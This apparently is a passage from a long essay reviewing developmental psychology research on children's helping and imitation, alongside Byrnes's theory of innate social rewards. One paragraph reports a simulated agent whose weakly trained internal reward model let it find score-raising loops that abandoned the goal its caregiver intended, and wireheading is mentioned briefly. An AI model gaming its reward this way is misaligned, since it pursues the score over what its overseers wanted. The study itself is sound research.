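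Songbirds show that a brain can generate reward by judging its own performance. A young bird memorises an adult's song and then practises thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the memory, and these error signals quieten when it sings to a mate. The bird learns which song to match, but its motivation to match it is innate. In 2012, Shimon Ullman and two colleagues used a computer model to show how a crude cue could train a richer concept. They proposed that infants start with a detector for one thing making another move, use it to learn what hands look like, and then learn where people are looking, because eyes tend to follow hands.

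The Thought Assessors remain a conjecture. Byrnes predicts that there are hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and related areas, but nobody has identified the full set or shown that they work as he describes. The claim that the cortex starts out nearly uniform and gets most of its content from learning is also disputed. Even for salt, the best-studied case, the brain mechanism is uncertain. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge found that meeting the salt lever while short of sodium greatly increased a marker of neural activity in reward-related regions. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main regions involved, did not change salt appetite.

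## Toddlers who help

A chick that follows a hen wants to be near her, which is different from wanting things to go well for her. Human children begin to do things for other people soon after their first birthday. They point to an object an adult is looking for, comfort someone who is hurt and pick up what somebody has dropped. A child who does this may want the other person's problem solved, or may want something that comes with helping, such as praise, a game with an adult or relief from an uncomfortable feeling. Toddlers can't explain which, so psychologists have varied what a child gets out of helping and observed the effect.

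### A dropped marker

In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested whether 24 children aged 18 months would help a man they had just met when he had trouble with a task. For example, he dropped a marker and couldn't reach it, or bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet while trying to put magazines inside. No child received praise or a reward for helping.

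Each of the ten situations had a control version that looked similar, but in which the man had no problem. In these versions, for example, he threw the marker on the floor on purpose, or bumped into the doors while lifting the magazines onto the top of the cabinet. Twelve children saw each version. In six of the ten situations, children did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man had a problem. A child who just liked tidying up or handing things to adults would have done it equally often in both versions. Twenty-two of the 24 children helped at least once, and 84 percent of the helping came within ten seconds, before the man had looked at the child or said what was wrong.

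Warneken and Tomasello argued that children this young could not have had much verbal encouragement to help, and that the man and many of the tasks were unfamiliar. They also tested three chimpanzees raised by people, which fetched objects their keeper was reaching for but did not reliably help with the other kinds of problem. *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees and young children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) reported a larger comparison, in which semi-free-ranging chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as infants did, whether or not they got a reward.

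### Paying toddlers in cubes

In 2008, Warneken and Tomasello reported in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* that rewarding toddlers for helping made them less helpful. If children helped for the sake of a reward, it should have made them more helpful. The toddlers were first shown a machine that jingled when someone dropped a cube into it. A woman at a desk then repeatedly dropped things she needed, and 36 children helped her five times each. She gave twelve of them a cube each time, thanked and praised another twelve, and said nothing to the remaining twelve.

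In the next phase, nobody got anything for helping, and the children often had to leave a musical toy to do it. Children the woman had ignored helped in 89 percent of trials and those she had praised in 81 percent, which was not a significant difference. Those she had given rewards helped in only 53 percent.

Simple reward learning does not predict this. Suppose the good feeling of helping is worth 1 to a child and a cube is worth another 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, five rewarded acts of helping raise the value of helping from 1 to about 1.97. When the rewards stop, the value falls to 1.48, then 1.24, and continues towards 1 without falling below it, so the rewarded children should have helped at least as often as the ignored ones. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that a child who receives a reward may come to see helping as only a means to something more valuable. The woman also told these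 children, "For this, you get a cube", which may have taught them that helping was a trade. *Extrinsic rewards diminish costly sharing in 3-year-olds* (2016) reports a similar effect of material rewards on sharing.

The second phase of the toddler experiment included only children who were already keen helpers. Another 18 did not qualify because they wouldn't leave their parent, never helped or helped too rarely. Warneken and Tomasello accept that material rewards might work better on children with little inclination to help.

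The result makes it unlikely that the children were helping to get cubes or similar prizes, but leaves open whether they helped to get a pleasant feeling. Warneken and Tomasello describe intrinsic motivation as finding the helpful act "inherently rewarding". In this research, then, a motive can count as intrinsic even if it depends on a reward inside the child.

### What a child's pupils reveal

A child who wants credit for helping has to do the helping, but one who wants the other person to get help should be satisfied when anyone provides it. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012) used this difference to test the two motives in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*. They measured the children's pupils, which widen with arousal if the light stays constant.

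Thirty-six two-year-olds took part, twelve in each of three groups. Each child sat on a parent's lap in front of a small house with a screen in its window, set up to look like a view of the inside. The screen showed a man stacking cans or drawing a picture. He dropped the last can or his crayon and reached for it, looking mildly distressed. A pattern of coloured bubbles then appeared while an eye tracker measured the child's pupils.

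The parent carried the child into the house, where the real man was reaching for the same object. What happened next depended on the group:

- In the help group, the parent let go and the child could hand the man the object. Ten of the twelve children did so both times, and the other two never did.
- In the third-person group, the parent held the child back while another adult picked up the object.
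- In the no-help group, the parent held the child back, nobody helped, and the man gave up reaching after a few seconds.

The parent then carried the child back to the window, the same bubbles appeared, and the eye tracker measured the child's pupils again. The man never finished his tower or picture in any group, so seeing the finished work could not explain a difference between the groups.

The researchers calculated

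change = (diameter after − diameter before) / diameter before

The pupils of children in the no-help group had widened by 11 percent on average, compared with 4 percent in both the help and third-person groups. The no-help group differed significantly from each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Hepach and colleagues concluded that the children wanted the man to get help and did not mainly want the credit, since children who wanted credit should have stayed aroused when somebody else helped him.

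The evidence that help mattered is stronger than the evidence that it didn't matter who helped. With only twelve children in each group and this much variation between them, the true difference between helping and watching could have been up to about 5 percentage points in either direction, compared with the 7-point gap between help and no help. So children may have got some extra satisfaction from helping in person that the experiment was too small to detect.

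### Other reasons for a child to relax

Pupils also widen with surprise, attention and mental effort, so researchers can't tell from a wide pupil alone what a child is reacting to. Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017) argue in *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation* that concern for the man fits the results no better than several other motives do. The table lists what each motive would lead a child to feel.

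| What the child wants | Child helps | Someone else helps | Nobody helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for helping | Relief | Still aroused | Still aroused |
| The man's need met | Relief | Relief | Still aroused |
| The object back in its place | Relief | Relief | Still aroused |
| To join in with the man | Relief | Relief, as the chance has passed | Still aroused |

The experiment is evidence against only the motive in the top row. Pletti and colleagues add that children in the no-help group may simply have been keeping an unfinished event in mind.

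Researchers later tried to separate the remaining motives. In an experiment by Pletti and colleagues, an adult needed only half of the 12 objects on the floor. Children with wider pupils were quicker to pick something up, whether or not the adult needed it. Pupil size also did not differ between children who picked up a useful object first and those who picked up a useless one. Pletti and colleagues think this fits a wish to play with the adult better than a wish to meet her need. However, in the second experiment in *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need* (Hepach, Vaish and colleagues, 2016), children watched one adult respond to another's need in the wrong way. Their arousal rose, but it did not rise in a version without a social situation. This is hard to explain if children only want objects put back.

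Another experiment led two- and three-year-olds to believe that they had spilled water on an adult's playground. They could then hand over a towel, but for some children another adult did so first. These children had wider pupils than the ones who handed over the towel themselves, so here it did matter who helped. Hepach and colleagues interpret the result as guilt, which they trace to concern for others. Pletti and colleagues reply that a child who cared only about the adult would have relaxed whoever brought the towel. The two explanations are compatible if children care about both the adult and their own part in the accident.

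### Relief as a reward

Even if the children relaxed because the man got help, their relief could be a reward. As in the model of salt appetite, the reward would be the amount by which a drive falls, here the child's tension. Suppose seeing the man reach for his crayon raises the child's tension from 0 to 4, and seeing him hold it brings the tension back to 0. The child gets a reward of 4 whoever picks up the crayon. An internal reward that depends on the man's situation would therefore produce equal relief in both cases, so the pupil study cannot rule out such a reward.

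On Byrnes's view, the child would come to care through such a reward. The child feels relief just after the man gets his crayon, and so learns to want people to get what they are reaching for. On the view that the child cares only about feelings, the man is just a source of tension. The two accounts make different predictions if the child can end the tension without helping, for instance by turning to a cartoon. Psychologists have given adults comparable ways to escape, but Hepach and colleagues gave the children none, since the parents decided when to leave. Still, the children in the no-help group were aroused even after their parents had carried them back to the window, so leaving the man did not immediately end whatever they were feeling.

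### Encouragement at home

The toddlers may have learned to help at home before they were tested in the laboratory. Audun Dahl observed infants in American families for a 2015 paper and found that their relatives often encouraged, thanked and praised them for helping. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* describes evidence that such support early in the second year is linked to helping both then and later. On this account, the 18-month-olds had been practising for months, and helping with the marker on the floor was a new form of something they already did.

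Dahl and colleagues tested the idea in 2017 with 69 infants aged 13 to 18 months. An adult encouraged half of them to help and praised them when they did, but did neither with the rest. Among infants under 15 months, those who were encouraged and praised helped about twice as often as the others, and they continued to help more on several trials after the encouragement and praise stopped. This treatment made no difference to the older infants. That may be why praise had no measurable effect in the experiment with the cubes, where the children were 20 months old and nearly all helped anyway.

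Infants also seem to depend heavily on signals from the adult. *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* found that one-and-a-half-year-olds helped just as much when the other person needed it less. It cites work in which 14-month-olds handed over only objects that someone was reaching for, and work by Barragan and Dweck in which infants helped far less without a warm-up game. A child who cared about the other person's need should not require a game first, although a shy child might.

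By the age of two, these signals matter less. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) describes earlier research in which children of 25 and 28 months solved a problem for an adult who was facing away and didn't know about it. Toddlers in other experiments helped whether or not anyone was watching. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2017) note that caregivers' presence and encouragement did not increase helping in the laboratory, but they point to Dahl's work on helping at home as a possible exception.

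Encouragement could teach a child to help even if the child doesn't end up helping for the sake of encouragement. A toddler whose parents cheer when Grandma gets her glasses back may come to want the cheering, the handing over or Grandma having her glasses, because all three happened together, much like reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level in CoinRun. Two-year-olds who help someone whose back is turned are not following the cue that came with the cheering, so at least part of what they learned to want is for the problem to be solved.

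### Helpers, hinderers and a hill

If babies too young to help anyone already showed concern for others, learning would be a less likely explanation. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported apparent evidence of such concern. Babies watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the researchers offered the babies both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Many people took this to mean that babies have an inborn preference for good behaviour.

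Attempts to repeat the experiment gave mixed results, so 37 laboratories on five continents agreed on a common procedure and registered it in advance. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports that they tested 1,018 babies aged five and a half to ten and a half months and could use the data from 567. Of the babies who saw a climber with a helper and a hinderer, 49.34 percent chose the helper. Of those who saw the characters push an inanimate object instead, 55.85 percent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from 50 percent.

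The published percentages imply that about 302 babies saw the climber, so the margin of error is roughly 6 percentage points. The true share of babies who choose the helper in this setup is therefore unlikely to be much above 55 percent, compared with 93 percent in the original experiment. Babies could still have a weaker preference for the helper, develop one later or show one in other kinds of test.

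The result removes one of the best-known reasons for thinking that people have moral preferences before they have had much chance to learn them. It doesn't directly affect the evidence that toddlers help, which comes from many experiments. Even the original finding would not have shown that the preference was inborn, because a six-month-old has depended since birth on people who feed, lift and comfort it. Someone who wants to explain human kindness by what is inborn now has more reason to look for something simpler from which children could learn to care, rather than a ready-made judgement about helpers.

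### Rewards for thinking about other people

In 2025 posts on social drives, Byrnes proposes two innate rewards that could do this. Sympathy reward makes it pleasant to think a friend is happy and unpleasant to think a friend is suffering. Approval reward makes it pleasant to think someone is pleased with you, especially someone you admire. Both depend on what a person is thinking, so neither is behaviourist in his sense.

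The difficulty is that genes cannot point to the concept of another person's frustration. Byrnes's solution uses the Thought Assessors, the circuits that learn to predict innate reactions. For the man and his crayon, it would work roughly like this:

1. The steering system reacts to faces, voices and other crude signs of people. An assessor learns which thoughts go with this reaction, so the mere thought of a person can set it off.
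2. The child has often been frustrated, and other assessors have learned which ideas go with that feeling. When the child notices that the man is frustrated, some of the same ideas become active, and the assessors briefly signal frustration.
3. The steering system now has two signals: the child is thinking about a person, and the thought involves frustration. An innate rule turns this combination into a penalty.
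4. When the man gets his crayon, the signal of frustration stops and so does the penalty. The child learns to want what brought this about.

The innate rule also depends on whether the child sees the other person as a friend or an enemy. Byrnes thinks the reward reverses for enemies, which would explain why people enjoy their enemies' misfortunes. The same circuitry produces approval reward when the other person's feeling is about the child. Since a thought is enough to trigger it, people can feel proud of something nobody else will ever discover.

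Combining the two rewards would explain both of the conflicting pupil experiments. A child who watches a stranger drop a crayon has done nothing wrong, so the sympathy reward dominates and it doesn't matter to the child who picks the crayon up. A child who has just spilled water on someone's playground also has a reputation to repair, and another adult who grabs the towel takes away the chance to repair it. But this explanation came after the results, and a theory with two adjustable rewards can fit many patterns.

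Sympathy reward has a weakness that resembles wireheading. It depends on thoughts about suffering, so a person can escape the penalty by thinking about something else, or by deciding that the victims deserve their suffering or don't really feel it. Byrnes accepts that people do this. But a person who already cares about someone will usually see looking away as abandoning them, just as the agent that values the button sees shorting the wire as destroying what it values.

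Like the Thought Assessors, these rewards are still a hypothesis. If Byrnes is right, evolution supplied rewards that respond to other people's feelings, and each child learns from those rewards whom and what to care about.

### When the caregiver leaves

If children help because of social reward, such as a parent's smile, their helping should fade when the parent is away. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) proposes that children avoid this by learning to predict what their caregiver would reward and rewarding themselves accordingly.

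They tested the idea on a simulated agent in a five-by-five grid with three obstacles. The agent could turn or step forward, and each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. Whenever it reached a green square, a caregiver gave it a social reward of 0.4, enough to offset eight steps forward. An episode lasted up to 20 steps. The caregiver was present for the first 6,000 episodes and then left for good.

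An ordinary reinforcement learner reached the green square reliably while the caregiver was there, but its performance dropped to zero soon after the caregiver left. Reaching the square no longer brought a reward, but each step still carried a penalty, so its best option was to stay where it was.

The second agent had an additional neural network, which Rong and Kleiman-Weiner call an internalized social reward model. The procedure was as follows:

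1. While the caregiver is present, the agent learns from her rewards in the usual way and stores each one along with the situation and action that led to it.
2. The additional network learns to predict the stored reward from the situation and action. Most actions earn no social reward, so the training examples contain a balanced mix of reward sizes.
3. When the caregiver leaves, the network's prediction takes the place of her reward, and the agent continues to learn from it.

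The agent's total reward at each step is therefore

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

Here Rₑ is the reward from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, and Rᵢ is the network's prediction of Rₛ. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is away. The ordinary learner treats her absence as a reward of zero, while the agent with the additional network fills in the missing reward with Rᵢ.

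With this change, the agent kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. Agents trained with one obstacle could also move to grids with five and learn there alone, using only their internal reward. They did significantly better than agents that had stopped learning, and about as well as agents that still had the caregiver.

The researchers then blocked a second player's path to the green square with a boulder, and the caregiver rewarded the agent only when that player reached the square. The agent learned to lift the boulder out of the way. After the caregiver left, the ordinary learner stopped helping, while the agent with the internal reward kept helping in grids it had never seen.

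Such an agent behaves like the toddlers who helped without praise. But in one test, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the internal reward model on only a twelfth of the usual data. After the caregiver left, the agent earned more internal reward but reached the goal less often, because it had found loops that scored well without leading to the green square. It was pursuing its own reward, which no longer matched what the caregiver had wanted. With more training, the two matched closely. Each doubling of the number of social rewards reduced the model's error about tenfold.

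The model shows that a learned internal reward can keep helpful behaviour going in a very simple world. It contains no data from children, so it doesn't show that they learn this way. It also fits both sides of the dispute over inheritance. The caregiver supplies the content of the concern, while reward learning turns it into behaviour. The agent can learn from her approval only because Rong and Kleiman-Weiner assumed that social reward already mattered to it. In a child, that would have to come from inborn makeup.

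### A child without social drives

These accounts make different predictions about a child born with no social drives. On Byrnes's account, such a child could come to want many real things, such as food, toys or a particular blanket, and could become very good at predicting people. But other people's suffering would not bother the child, who would help only when it was useful. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's model leads to the same conclusion for a different reason. If the child doesn't value a caregiver's smile, there is no social reward to internalise. The child might still help in exchange for cubes, for as long as they were supplied.

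The inheritance view could predict either outcome for this child, who has no social drives, because it includes two sources of concern. If concern comes from inborn makeup, the child lacks it. If people absorb concern by copying others, the way a language model learns from text, a child surrounded by kind people should turn out fairly kind anyway. An account based on encouragement alone would also predict that enough praise produces a normal helper, but praise only works on a child who likes it.

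No known child lacks social drives completely. The nearest evidence comes from children with callous and unemotional traits, meaning unusually little guilt, empathy or concern for others. In a 2005 study of 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old British twins, Essi Viding and colleagues compared teachers' ratings of these traits in identical twins, who share all their genes, and fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. They estimated that genes accounted for 67 percent of the difference between children with extremely high levels of these traits and the rest, while growing up in the same home accounted for almost none.

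These children do not seem to lack knowledge of other people. In 2010, Alice Jones and colleagues compared boys with psychopathic tendencies, boys with autism and other boys. The boys with psychopathic tendencies could work out what someone else was thinking but reported caring less about the feelings of people they had hurt. The boys with autism had more trouble working out thoughts but cared roughly as much as other boys did. Evidently a child can learn a great deal about people without coming to care about them as much as usual. In a 2005 study of parent training by David Hawes and Mark Dadds, boys with high levels of callous traits responded less well than others to time-outs but about as well to rewards for good behaviour, so their ability to learn from reward was not generally impaired.

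We would expect this pattern if the children were callous because of weak social drives rather than weak learning. But heritability does not show what the genes do. They might weaken sympathy or the reward from approval, reduce fear, or make a child harder to raise and so change how parents behave.

Adoption studies can separate some of these influences, because the parents who pass on the genes do not raise the child. Luke Hyde and colleagues followed 561 adoptive families in a 2016 study. Children whose birth mothers had a history of severe antisocial behaviour showed more callousness at 27 months, despite having little or no contact with them. The link was weaker where the adoptive mother had praised and encouraged the child a lot at 18 months, so at least some of the children at genetic risk must have been able to respond to praise.

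## Children who copy others

The commenter thought that most human learning is imitation, and that imitation is one of the two ways people come to care about the world. If so, children should copy others early and readily without needing a reward, and they should pick up adults' concerns as well as their behaviour. A child could copy much of what adults do and still get all of its concerns from somewhere else.

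### How to hunt a seal

Sutton, who co-wrote the chapter that started the dispute, doesn't think infants learn by imitation at all. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that children begin by imitating and later learn from experience, but Sutton disagreed. He sees infants wave their hands and move their eyes without being shown how. An infant may want to make the same sound as its mother, but it never gets an example of the muscle movements needed to make it. Sutton said that animals have basic learning processes for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation. He regarded school as a late exception, and pointed out that squirrels learn all about their world without it.

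Patel answered with an argument from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. To live in the Arctic, a person has to find a seal, make the bait, kill the animal and prepare the meat so that it isn't poisonous. Nobody could work out all these steps alone, so each generation has to begin by copying its elders and can then make small improvements. Sutton agreed, but said culture was still "a small thing" on top of trial and error and prediction.

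Sutton and Patel were judging the importance of culture by different standards. Sutton was interested in what people share with squirrels, and most of that, such as seeing, moving and finding food, owes little to culture. Patel wanted to know why people can build semiconductors and squirrels can't. Even if Sutton is right that culture accounts for a small part of what a person learns, that part could include most of what makes the person care about one thing rather than another.

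Henrich's work also contains a reason to think that learning from one's own rewards would sometimes destroy useful knowledge. Cassava, a root that many people in Africa and South America eat, contains cyanide. Cooks make it safe by a long sequence of cutting, soaking and drying, often without knowing why the sequence works. Henrich points out that a shorter method can remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, while the remaining poison does its damage over years. A cook who skipped a step would save work and notice nothing wrong. Under the textbook aim, with a discount of 0.99 per day, harm ten years away has a weight of

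0.99³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0000000000000001

so the saved work would win easily. A cook who copies every step, including those that seem pointless, is safer than one who keeps only the steps that visibly help.

But people can pass on skills without copying anyone's movements. Psychologists usually use "imitation" only for copying how someone moves, and call it "emulation" when the observer reproduces the result by other means. In a 2009 experiment, Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen asked people to make paper aeroplanes that would fly as far as possible, while newcomers gradually replaced the earlier builders. The planes improved about as much when newcomers saw only the finished ones as when they watched others make them.

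In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel wrote that evolution produced a reinforcement learner that can selectively imitate. He said people don't acquire culture by predicting the next word, as a language model does, or by pursuing a single well-defined reward. Byrnes could accept most of that description, and would add that reward determines whom and what the learner imitates.

### Newborns and tongues

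Sutton's claim about infants conflicts with a famous experiment. Meltzoff and Moore (1977), in *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates*, reported that babies two to three weeks old copy facial gestures. A baby that age has never seen its own face, so to copy a protruding tongue it has to match something it sees with a movement it can only feel. If babies could do this without practice, evolution would have given them the translation from sight to muscle command that Byrnes says people lack.

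In the first of two experiments, an adult showed six babies four gestures: pushing out the lips, opening the mouth, sticking out the tongue and moving the fingers one after another. He made each gesture four times in 15 seconds and then kept a blank face for 20 seconds while a camera recorded the baby. Student volunteers who didn't know which gesture the baby had seen watched the recordings and ranked the gestures by how likely the baby was to be copying them. For all four gestures, they picked the right one more often than expected by chance.

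In the first experiment, the adult had sometimes repeated a gesture because the baby wasn't looking, and he might have stopped when the baby happened to match it. So in the second experiment, 12 babies sucked on a pacifier during the demonstration, which kept the adult from seeing any response. After he took the pacifier out, the babies stuck out their tongues more often if they had just seen a tongue than if they had seen an open mouth, and they opened their mouths more often if they had just seen an open mouth. Meltzoff and Moore argued that reward couldn't explain this, because the adult didn't smile or speak, and the parents didn't know what the experiment was about and so had no reason to practise with their babies at home.

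Almost forty years later, *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues, 2016) tested the claim on 106 babies. Each baby saw 11 one-minute demonstrations at one, three, six and nine weeks of age. In nine of them, a person made a gesture or sound. In the other two, an object moved in a way that resembled a gesture, with a spoon poking out of a tube or a box opening. A baby that imitates should stick out its tongue more often after seeing a person do so than after any of the other ten demonstrations.

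None of the nine gestures passed this test in the 64 babies with usable data from every age. The babies stuck out their tongues more when shown a tongue than when shown seven of the other demonstrations. But they did it about as often when shown an opening mouth, a happy face or a sad face, so they can't have been copying the tongue in particular.

The results also show how earlier researchers could have found imitation. When Oostenbroek and colleagues compared the tongue only with the opening mouth, as Meltzoff and Moore had done, they found a significant difference at one week and at nine weeks. Nine gestures at four ages gave 36 sets of results. In 14 of these, babies made the matching gesture significantly more often than they did for at least one other demonstration, but they never did so for all ten. If each comparison has a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly favouring imitation, and the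 comparisons are independent, chance alone should produce about

36 × (1 − 0.975¹⁰) ≈ 8

such sets. The comparisons were not really independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a researcher with one gesture, one age and one control could easily have come away with a positive result.

Meltzoff and colleagues replied in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*. They listed 11 flaws in the design, reanalysed the raw data and found that the babies had copied tongue movements at all four ages. *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) calls this reanalysis "statistically liberal". It also reports that babies who seemed to be better imitators did not show more advanced social behaviour later, although they should have if imitation at birth were its foundation. Other studies continue to report imitation. In *Positive evidence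 for neonatal imitation* (2019), Nagy, Pilling and colleagues examined recordings of 42 babies up to three days old frame by frame and concluded that the babies copied tongue, head and finger movements.

In 2021, Jacqueline Davis and colleagues combined 336 results from studies of newborn imitation. They found signs that journals had favoured positive findings, and that a few laboratories were much more likely than others to get large effects. Differences in method did not explain why some researchers failed to find imitation. Newborns may still imitate weakly, but the evidence is now poor support for the view that people start life as imitators. Even the positive results concern copying a few movements of the face, head and hands, which is very different from adopting a value.

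### How a child could learn to copy

Older children certainly do copy faces and gestures, so they must solve the matching problem somehow. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks they learn the solution, mostly from other people. Her proposal works as follows:

1. A baby sticks out its tongue for no particular reason.
2. A parent playfully does the same. The baby now sees a tongue while it is moving its own.
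3. The baby's brain connects the sight with the movement because they occurred together, as a dog connects a bell with food.
4. After enough repetitions, the sight of a tongue tends to activate the movement.

Often seeing an action while doing it is enough for a baby to learn to imitate, even if the baby doesn't know that what it sees looks like what it does. Games, dances, mirrors and parents who copy their babies all provide this experience. Heyes calls imitation a "cognitive gadget", meaning a skill that children assemble from ordinary learning processes with the help of their culture.

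The theory predicts that different experience will produce different connections. When adults watch someone move an index finger, the muscles of their own index finger become slightly active. Researchers trained people to move their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move. Afterwards, seeing an index finger move activated the muscles of their little finger more than those of their index finger. If the link between seeing a movement and making it were innate, it should have been harder to reverse.

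If Heyes is right, people have to learn to imitate, so defenders of the inheritance view cannot treat imitation as a source of concern independent of a person's own learning. But this doesn't show that Byrnes is right, because the connections in Heyes's account form when two things happen together, with no need for a reward. Once these connections have formed, the brain can turn an observation into a movement. People in conversation often copy each other's gestures without noticing, which looks more like an automatic response than a choice.

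Her theory explains how a child can copy but not why it would want to. Seeing a yawn can make a person yawn, but a child also needs a motive to copy anything that takes effort, such as playing the violin. Researchers do not yet know whether children's strong motivation to copy is innate or comes from the approval they have received for copying.

Reward can be enough to teach an artificial agent to copy others, if copying helps it earn the reward. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described agents that earned reward by visiting coloured spheres in the correct order in a simulated landscape. The agents didn't know the order, but a bot that did sometimes accompanied them during training. They learned to follow the bot, helped by an extra training task of predicting where it was. They could then follow a human player they had never met, and repeat the route after the player had gone.

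### A box with a useless hole

Children copy actions that don't help them get a reward. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten discovered this by comparing children with chimpanzees in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (2005). They used a box with one hole in the top and another in the front. An adult removed a bolt from the top, pushed a stick into the upper hole, then opened a small door and used the stick to get a reward out of the front. The upper hole led only to a barrier, so the actions at the top did not help the adult reach the reward. One version of the box was opaque, and the other was transparent, so anyone watching could see the stick hit the barrier.

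Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda tried both versions. The six that began with the opaque box, where they couldn't see what the stick did inside, put it into the useless hole in a median of 59 percent of their attempts to insert it. This fell to 6 percent when they moved on to the transparent box and could see that the step was pointless. The six that began with the transparent box had a median of 0 percent, and mostly continued to ignore the hole when they moved on to the opaque box.

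Sixteen Scottish nursery children, with an average age of four, copied the useless actions with both boxes. They did so even though the experimenter had left the room, after telling them that they could do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward and that she wouldn't be able to see them. She did this because children in a pilot test had told her that they thought the game was about copying her.

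Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) gave this behaviour its name in *The hidden structure of overimitation*. They first trained children aged three to five to spot silly steps, such as stroking a jar with a feather before taking a toy out of it. The children then watched an adult operate unfamiliar objects using similarly silly steps. They copied these steps even after the adult told them to copy only what was necessary. Time pressure did not reliably stop them either. The researchers concluded that watching an adult act on purpose changes what children believe about how an object works, so that they think the silly steps have an effect.

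Many of these children came from Western cities, where adults constantly show children how to use things. Perhaps such teaching had led them to treat every demonstration as a lesson. Mark Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli tested this in 2010 with 32 children aged two to six. Half lived in Brisbane and half in Bushman communities in the Kalahari Desert, where children learn mainly by watching and trying for themselves. Half of each group watched an adult open three boxes. The adult first did something useless, such as circling a stick on the lid, and then used the same stick to open the box in a needlessly difficult way.

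| Children | Boxes on which they made the useless action (out of 3) |
|---|---|
| Brisbane, after a demonstration | 2.50 |
| Kalahari, after a demonstration | 2.88 |
| Both places, no demonstration | 0.13 |

The difference between the two places was not significant. Nielsen and Tomaselli then tested 62 more Bushman children, aged 2 to 13, in a South African settlement. Twenty-eight could explore the boxes before seeing anyone use them, and ten of them worked out how to open all three by hand. After the demonstration, all ten copied the useless action and the awkward use of the stick on all three boxes. Among the children who saw the demonstration first, those aged six and over copied more than the younger ones.

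### Wanting to copy

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that people always copy others because they want to, and that this desire always comes ultimately from reward, although they may not be conscious of it. His evidence is that people are choosy about whom they copy. For example, they might copy a skateboarder they admire but not one they despise.

In a later comment, he distinguished two reasons for copying. If you already want an apple and see someone take one from a cabinet, you may go to the same cabinet, having learned how to get what you wanted. Or you may admire someone so much that whatever they want begins to seem like a good idea, and so acquire a new desire.

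The ten children who had opened the boxes by hand are a useful test because they already knew how to get the toy. Suppose the toy is worth 1 and the effort of the extra steps subtracts 0.1. Copying the adult is then worth 0.9, so a child who wants only the toy should ignore the demonstration and keep opening the box by hand. The children switched to copying at once, before it had brought them any reward in the game. Either they wanted something besides the toy, they had changed their minds about how to get it, or they copied without wanting anything by it.

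Researchers have defended several explanations for why children copy useless steps. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe two of them. In one, the child mistakes a useless step for a necessary one. In the other, the child takes the demonstration as the right way to do things, which everyone ought to follow. A child may also copy to please the adult or to feel close to them.

Most of these are compatible with Byrnes's view, because he expects innate social drives to produce motives like wanting to please, belong or follow the rules. In 2009, Harriet Over and Malinda Carpenter showed five-year-olds short films in which a group of moving shapes excluded one of them. These children then copied an adult's actions more closely than children who had watched a film without exclusion. The task was the same for both groups, so the films about exclusion had probably made the children more anxious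 to belong. Other researchers have found that young children prefer to copy an adult whom bystanders are paying attention to. This fits both Henrich's view that learners look for people with prestige and Byrnes's example of the skateboarder.

If children copied mainly to please the person in front of them, though, they should copy less when that person isn't interested. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) tested this at Edinburgh Zoo in *Social Learning in the Real-World*. They disguised a puzzle box as an ordinary exhibit and had someone posing as a visitor open it with unnecessary steps. The people who came along next didn't know they were in an experiment, and nobody had pressured them to copy. Most of the children who watched, and most of the adults, copied every unnecessary step.

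Eye contact doesn't seem to increase copying either. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, gave 94 children aged five to eight a similar task with familiar objects, so the children had little to work out about cause and effect. Copying rose with age. The older children copied more when the adult was in the room than when they watched a video, as we would expect if their motive were social. But they also copied more when the adult did not make eye contact.

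Admiration doesn't explain the South African results very well. Half of the demonstrators came from the local community and half were visiting strangers, and the children copied both equally. The children may have respected any adult who seemed to know about the boxes. But unless Byrnes specifies in advance which people a child will want to copy, his theory can explain any result. His allowance for unconscious motives creates the same problem. To refute him, researchers would need to find deliberate, effortful copying that continues unchanged after they remove every plausible reward for it, and nobody has done that.

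The explanation that Lyons and colleagues give is compatible with reward learning in a different way. If the child really comes to believe that the feather helps to open the jar, it has acquired that belief by watching, without any reward, and its ordinary wish for the toy then leads it to use the feather. Byrnes would treat this like the case of the apple in the cabinet. So a child can take beliefs from other people even if all of its motives come from reward.

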